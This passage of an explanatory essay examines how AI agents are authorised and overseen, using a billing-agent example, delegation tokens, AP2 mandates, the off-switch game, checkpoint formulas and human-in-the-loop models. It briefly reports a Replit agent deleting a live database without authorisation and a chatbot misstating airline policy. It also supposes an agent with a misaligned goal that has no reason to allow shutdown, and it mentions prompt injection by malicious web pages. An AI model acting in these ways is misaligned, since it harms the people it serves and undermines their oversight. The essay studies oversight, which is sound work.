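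1. The manager logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token (a small digital document) identifying her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the billing service, which checks them before accepting a change.

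Many agents now use a person's login, so the agent's actions appear in the logs as the person's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the token names both the user and the agent.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "update the tax library", from limits on resources, such as "write only to the billing service". Ordinary software can enforce resource limits exactly, but task limits usually need interpretation. They conclude that permissions in everyday language are too unreliable to use alone, because a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts. They suggest that a language model translate the user's sentence into formal rules for the user to review. In their example, a user allows access to one project's directories but not to the financial folders, and the model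 writes a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". The user still has to notice if the model misses a folder with a less obvious name.

A resource limit could catch the repointed alias. If the token identifies the billing service by its cryptographic identity instead of the alias "billing-live", and the refunds service checks the tokens it receives, it will reject the token because it was meant for billing. Delegation also helps with the cancellation that never reached the agent. The manager can revoke the token on Wednesday, and any service that checks for revocations will then refuse the agent's changes.

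An agent that delegates work to helpers is harder to tie to what its principal wants. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login protocol, requires that nobody in a chain of delegation pass on more permissions than they hold, and recommends time limits. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying chains with several steps. Limiting permissions also doesn't ensure that the task is passed on correctly. The agent could give a helper very narrow access to the billing service and a garbled account of what to do there. Otsuka and colleagues list semantic intent verification, which means checking what an agent intends to do, among the problems that no current technology solves.

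### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

Payment companies are developing signed instructions for agents that shop. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. In April 2026, it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets login standards. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a working group there will develop AP2 further, along with Mastercard's related framework, Verifiable Intent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* reported in October 2026 that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is working on a way for the parties to a card payment to find out what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

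AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls its signed instructions mandates. One covers what the agent may buy and another covers how it may pay. If a user wants the agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price falls, and won't be there to approve the purchase, the procedure is as follows:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that list the acceptable items, merchants and budget, along with the agent's public key.
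2. A screen controlled by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the draft to the user. The user approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs it.
3. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the merchant signs the contents of the cart. The agent then signs "closed" mandates tied to that cart by a hash.
4. Ordinary code run by the merchant and the payment companies checks the signatures and confirms that the purchase meets the user's conditions.

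A malicious web page may change what the agent tries to do, but the agent can't alter the list of items or raise the budget without invalidating the user's signature.

The signature doesn't guarantee that the list was right. In the documentation's sample mandate, the item's title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and only its product code shows that it is a women's size 9. Suppose a man tells his agent to buy him the gold SuperShoes in a size 9, and the agent puts the code for the women's 9 in the mandate. If the screen shows him only the title, he will probably approve it. The shoes then won't fit him, even though every signature is valid and the cart matches the mandate.

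AP2's specification leaves open how the agent works out what the user wants. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes Verifiable Intent as evidence of "what the user actually approved", a description that is more accurate than the name. This evidence would help in a dispute over the shoes by showing that the merchant sent what the mandate specified and that the mistake happened before the user signed.

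People who receive too many requests start approving them without reading, even if the screen shows every detail. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue and recommend that fixed rules handle routine cases so that users only have to consider unusual or sensitive ones.

### When an agent should ask

An agent that isn't sure what its principal meant can ask. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this in 2016 as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff but only the person knows what produces it. The robot therefore does best by learning from what the person says and does.

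*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same researchers, analyses a simpler case. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the billing agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a change is worth 10 to the retailer and a 20 percent chance that it does damage worth −30. The value of acting immediately is

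0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If the agent waits and the manager always judges correctly, she allows the good change and blocks the bad one, so the value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is therefore much better than acting or switching off.

If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of change it is, the value of waiting is

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e

This is greater than 2 as long as she is wrong less than about 43 percent of the time. But the margin shrinks as the agent grows more confident:

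| Agent's confidence that the change is good | Act immediately | Wait for a manager who is always right | Wait for a manager who is wrong 10 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 98 percent | 9.2 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 100 percent | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

An agent that is 98 percent confident gains by waiting only if its manager is wrong less than about 6 percent of the time. An agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even if its manager is never wrong.

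These values depend on the agent's estimate of its chances, which may be badly wrong. After someone repoints the alias, the agent could be 98 percent confident that a change is good and still be about to damage the refunds service. The manager's errors may also be concentrated in the cases that matter most. If her screen shows only "billing-live", she will approve good and bad changes alike, and waiting for her decision will be worth no more than acting without it.

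More fundamentally, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly assumes that the robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility. The game therefore explains why an agent that already serves the manager would let her stop it. An agent that had adopted the goal of exporting customer records would judge the same three choices by that goal, and would have no such reason to wait.

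### How often to check

An agent won't ask about a mistake if it is confident that its work is correct, so someone also has to check the work at intervals. Li and colleagues model how far apart these checks can be. They divide a job into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits, tests and retries. If each unit has at least probability p of being correct when all the units before it were correct, then the probability that L units in a row are correct is at least p^L. The units don't have to be independent, because p already takes the earlier ones into account.

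The designer chooses a target, τ, for the probability that the work between two checks contains no errors. The guarantee meets the target if

p^L ≥ τ

Taking logarithms gives L ln p ≥ ln τ. Since p is less than 1, ln p is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

L ≤ ln τ / ln p

The longest allowed spacing, L\*, is the largest whole number that satisfies this, which mathematicians write as

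L\* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

For τ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the ratio is 0.6931 / 0.0513, or about 13.5, so L\* is 13. For p = 0.99 it is about 68.97, so L\* is 68. An agent that makes a fifth as many errors can therefore work about five times as long between checks.

A target of 0.5 is low, since it allows up to half of all stretches to contain an error when the check begins. Raising τ to 0.9 reduces L\* to 2 for p = 0.95. The formula leaves out how harmful an error would be and how good the check is, so a designer has to consider both when choosing τ.

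Li and colleagues also estimate the remaining risk for a job of 100 units with p = 0.95. They assume that each check finds and repairs an existing error with probability 0.99 and never spoils correct work. With checks every 13 units, eight in all, the probability that at least one check leaves an error is at most 3.83 percent. With a single check at the end, the probability that an error remains is at most 0.994 percent.

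The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that fewer checks are safer. The 3.83 percent includes errors that one check misses and a later check repairs, while the 0.994 percent covers only errors that remain at the end. Suppose p is exactly 0.95 and every check, including the last, can repair whatever earlier ones missed. The final stretch of work is nine units long, so the work contains an error just before the last check about 37 percent of the time. The last check misses one error in a hundred. Under these assumptions, about 0.37 percent of jobs with eight checks end with an error, compared with 0.994 percent of jobs with one check.

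Both published figures are also upper limits. The true risks could be much lower, and either could be the larger. The calculation uses the same success rate for a check of 100 units as for a check of 13, although a week's work is probably harder to review than half a day's. If the single check caught only 90 percent of errors, its upper limit would rise to 9.9 percent.

Some errors have to be caught before the next scheduled check. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent made by Replit that deleted a live database without authorisation, during a period when no changes were allowed. A review at the end of the week would have come too late to prevent this, so they recommend an additional check before any serious irreversible action.

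The model suits occasional slips better than a change of purpose. Once the alias points to the refunds service, every deployment goes to the wrong place, so a value of p measured in normal weeks no longer applies. A reviewer who reads only the agent's log also could not notice the mistake, however often she read it. Li and colleagues point out that the formula still gives a spacing when checks correct nothing, but that checks at that spacing don't make the work more reliable.

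### Who may change the goal

Li and colleagues call human judgment an "ineliminable structural requirement" for any AI system meant to serve people. They mean that people must authorise and revise the system's goals, even if machines do all the routine checking. Their argument is partly informational, because a system may need facts from outside its record, and partly normative, because people or institutions should have authority over its goals.

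The informational part doesn't establish the normative one. A signed reply from a directory can supply a missing address without involving any person. Complete information wouldn't give the agent authority either. If it could predict perfectly that the manager would cancel the update tomorrow, it might sensibly pause and ask her, but the update would remain authorised until she cancelled it.

Because the manager has authority over the agent's goal, her decisions determine what counts as drift. The agent's record may not include those decisions, so checking for drift can require outside information. Signed instructions and revocable tokens are ways to provide it.

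The normative claim needs its own support, some of which comes from definitions. Li and colleagues consider only systems that serve human purposes, and they define a principal as a person or institution. It follows almost immediately that human authority is indispensable. Someone who thinks AI systems should sometimes choose their own goals would reject that starting point, and the paper's theorems don't address this objection.

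A better argument is that if an institution has to answer for the standards its systems announce, it has a good reason to control who can change them. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. This argument is about liability, however, and doesn't show that people set better goals.

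Gabriel's distinction between facts and values also gives some support, because an AI system cannot discover what it should do just by studying everyone's choices. But the manager's approval doesn't make a goal good either. It only authorises the goal, and Li and colleagues leave society to judge whether a principal's standard is legitimate.

Li and colleagues' conclusion also allows a great deal of delegation, as long as the authority remains traceable to people or institutions. The retailer could authorise the agent to choose which faults to fix first, or even to revise larger goals within limits. A long series of delegations could meet this condition even if the last human decision was to approve a policy years ago that nobody has reread since. The condition therefore doesn't settle how often people should exercise their authority.

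### How well people check

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Among other things, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations and stop it. Updating a tax library is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the retailer could still use these requirements as a guide. The website AIhub reports that the proposed Digital Omnibus has pushed meaningful enforcement of the Act to 2027–2028.

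A law that requires a stop button can't ensure that anyone notices when to press it. JOLT Digest, a legal publication at Harvard, describes an air crash in which the autopilot switched itself off and the crew, who had been supervising passively, could not regain control. People who oversee a system that is usually right learn to stop paying attention. They also get less practice at the work, but still have to handle the hardest cases. If the manager has approved 200 correct deployments in a row, she will probably look less carefully at the next one.

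Adding a person doesn't always improve the result. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the billing agent gets 95 percent of changes right, and a reviewer corrects 80 percent of its errors but spoils 5 percent of its correct changes. The share of correct changes after the review is

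0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.9425

The review has lowered the success rate slightly, because there were 19 correct changes to spoil for every error to fix. The checkpoint model rules this out with the assumption that a check never damages correct work. A retailer that uses the model has to test whether its own reviewers meet that condition.

These findings support giving people fewer, better-prepared decisions. They don't justify removing people's authority over the goal, because the experiments measured how well people and AI performed tasks, not who was entitled to set them. Li and colleagues say that a human check works only if the person has adequate evidence, time and power to intervene. The manager, for example, might need to see the service's actual address and a sample of old and new invoices, and be able to stop the deployment.

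How much a person can contribute also depends on when the system consults her. Maurice Chiodo and colleagues, in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, analyse this with oracle machines. An oracle machine is a program that can put questions to an outside source and use the answers, even if no program could compute them. The paper distinguishes three arrangements:

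- **Monitoring:** the program does all the work and the person only watches, as when the manager follows the agent on a dashboard.
- **A single decision at the end:** the program turns its problem into one question, and the person's answer is the final result. The agent might ask the manager only whether to deploy.
- **Continuing interaction:** the program can ask many questions, choose each in the light of earlier answers, and go on working with the replies.

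The third arrangement is more powerful than the second even with the same person. Suppose she could always say correctly whether a program stops. In the third arrangement, the system could find out whether a program runs forever by asking her whether it stops and reversing her answer. In the second, her answer is final, so the system would have to rephrase the question as one about whether some program stops, and no general method can do that for every question about running forever.

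If a person makes only the final decision, in practice the agent frames the question. When it asks "Deploy to billing-live?", nothing prompts the manager to say that she cancelled the job or to ask where the name points. Chiodo and colleagues find that arrangements for human oversight differ greatly in safety and legal status, and that UK and EU law concentrates on ones that may not achieve what lawmakers want.

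The program consults the person as it would an oracle, but she can make mistakes, whereas an oracle's answers in computability theory are correct by definition. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses a more realistic model in which a human judge may answer the same question differently each time. In that model, asking several times and taking the majority answer would reduce errors. But the model's repeated answers are independent, and a manager with the wrong address in front of her will give the same wrong answer every time.

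Nothing in this work shows that people can decide questions that no machine can, and the manager doesn't need that ability to have authority over the goal. Her decision itself cancels the update, so she isn't solving a problem that the agent found too hard.
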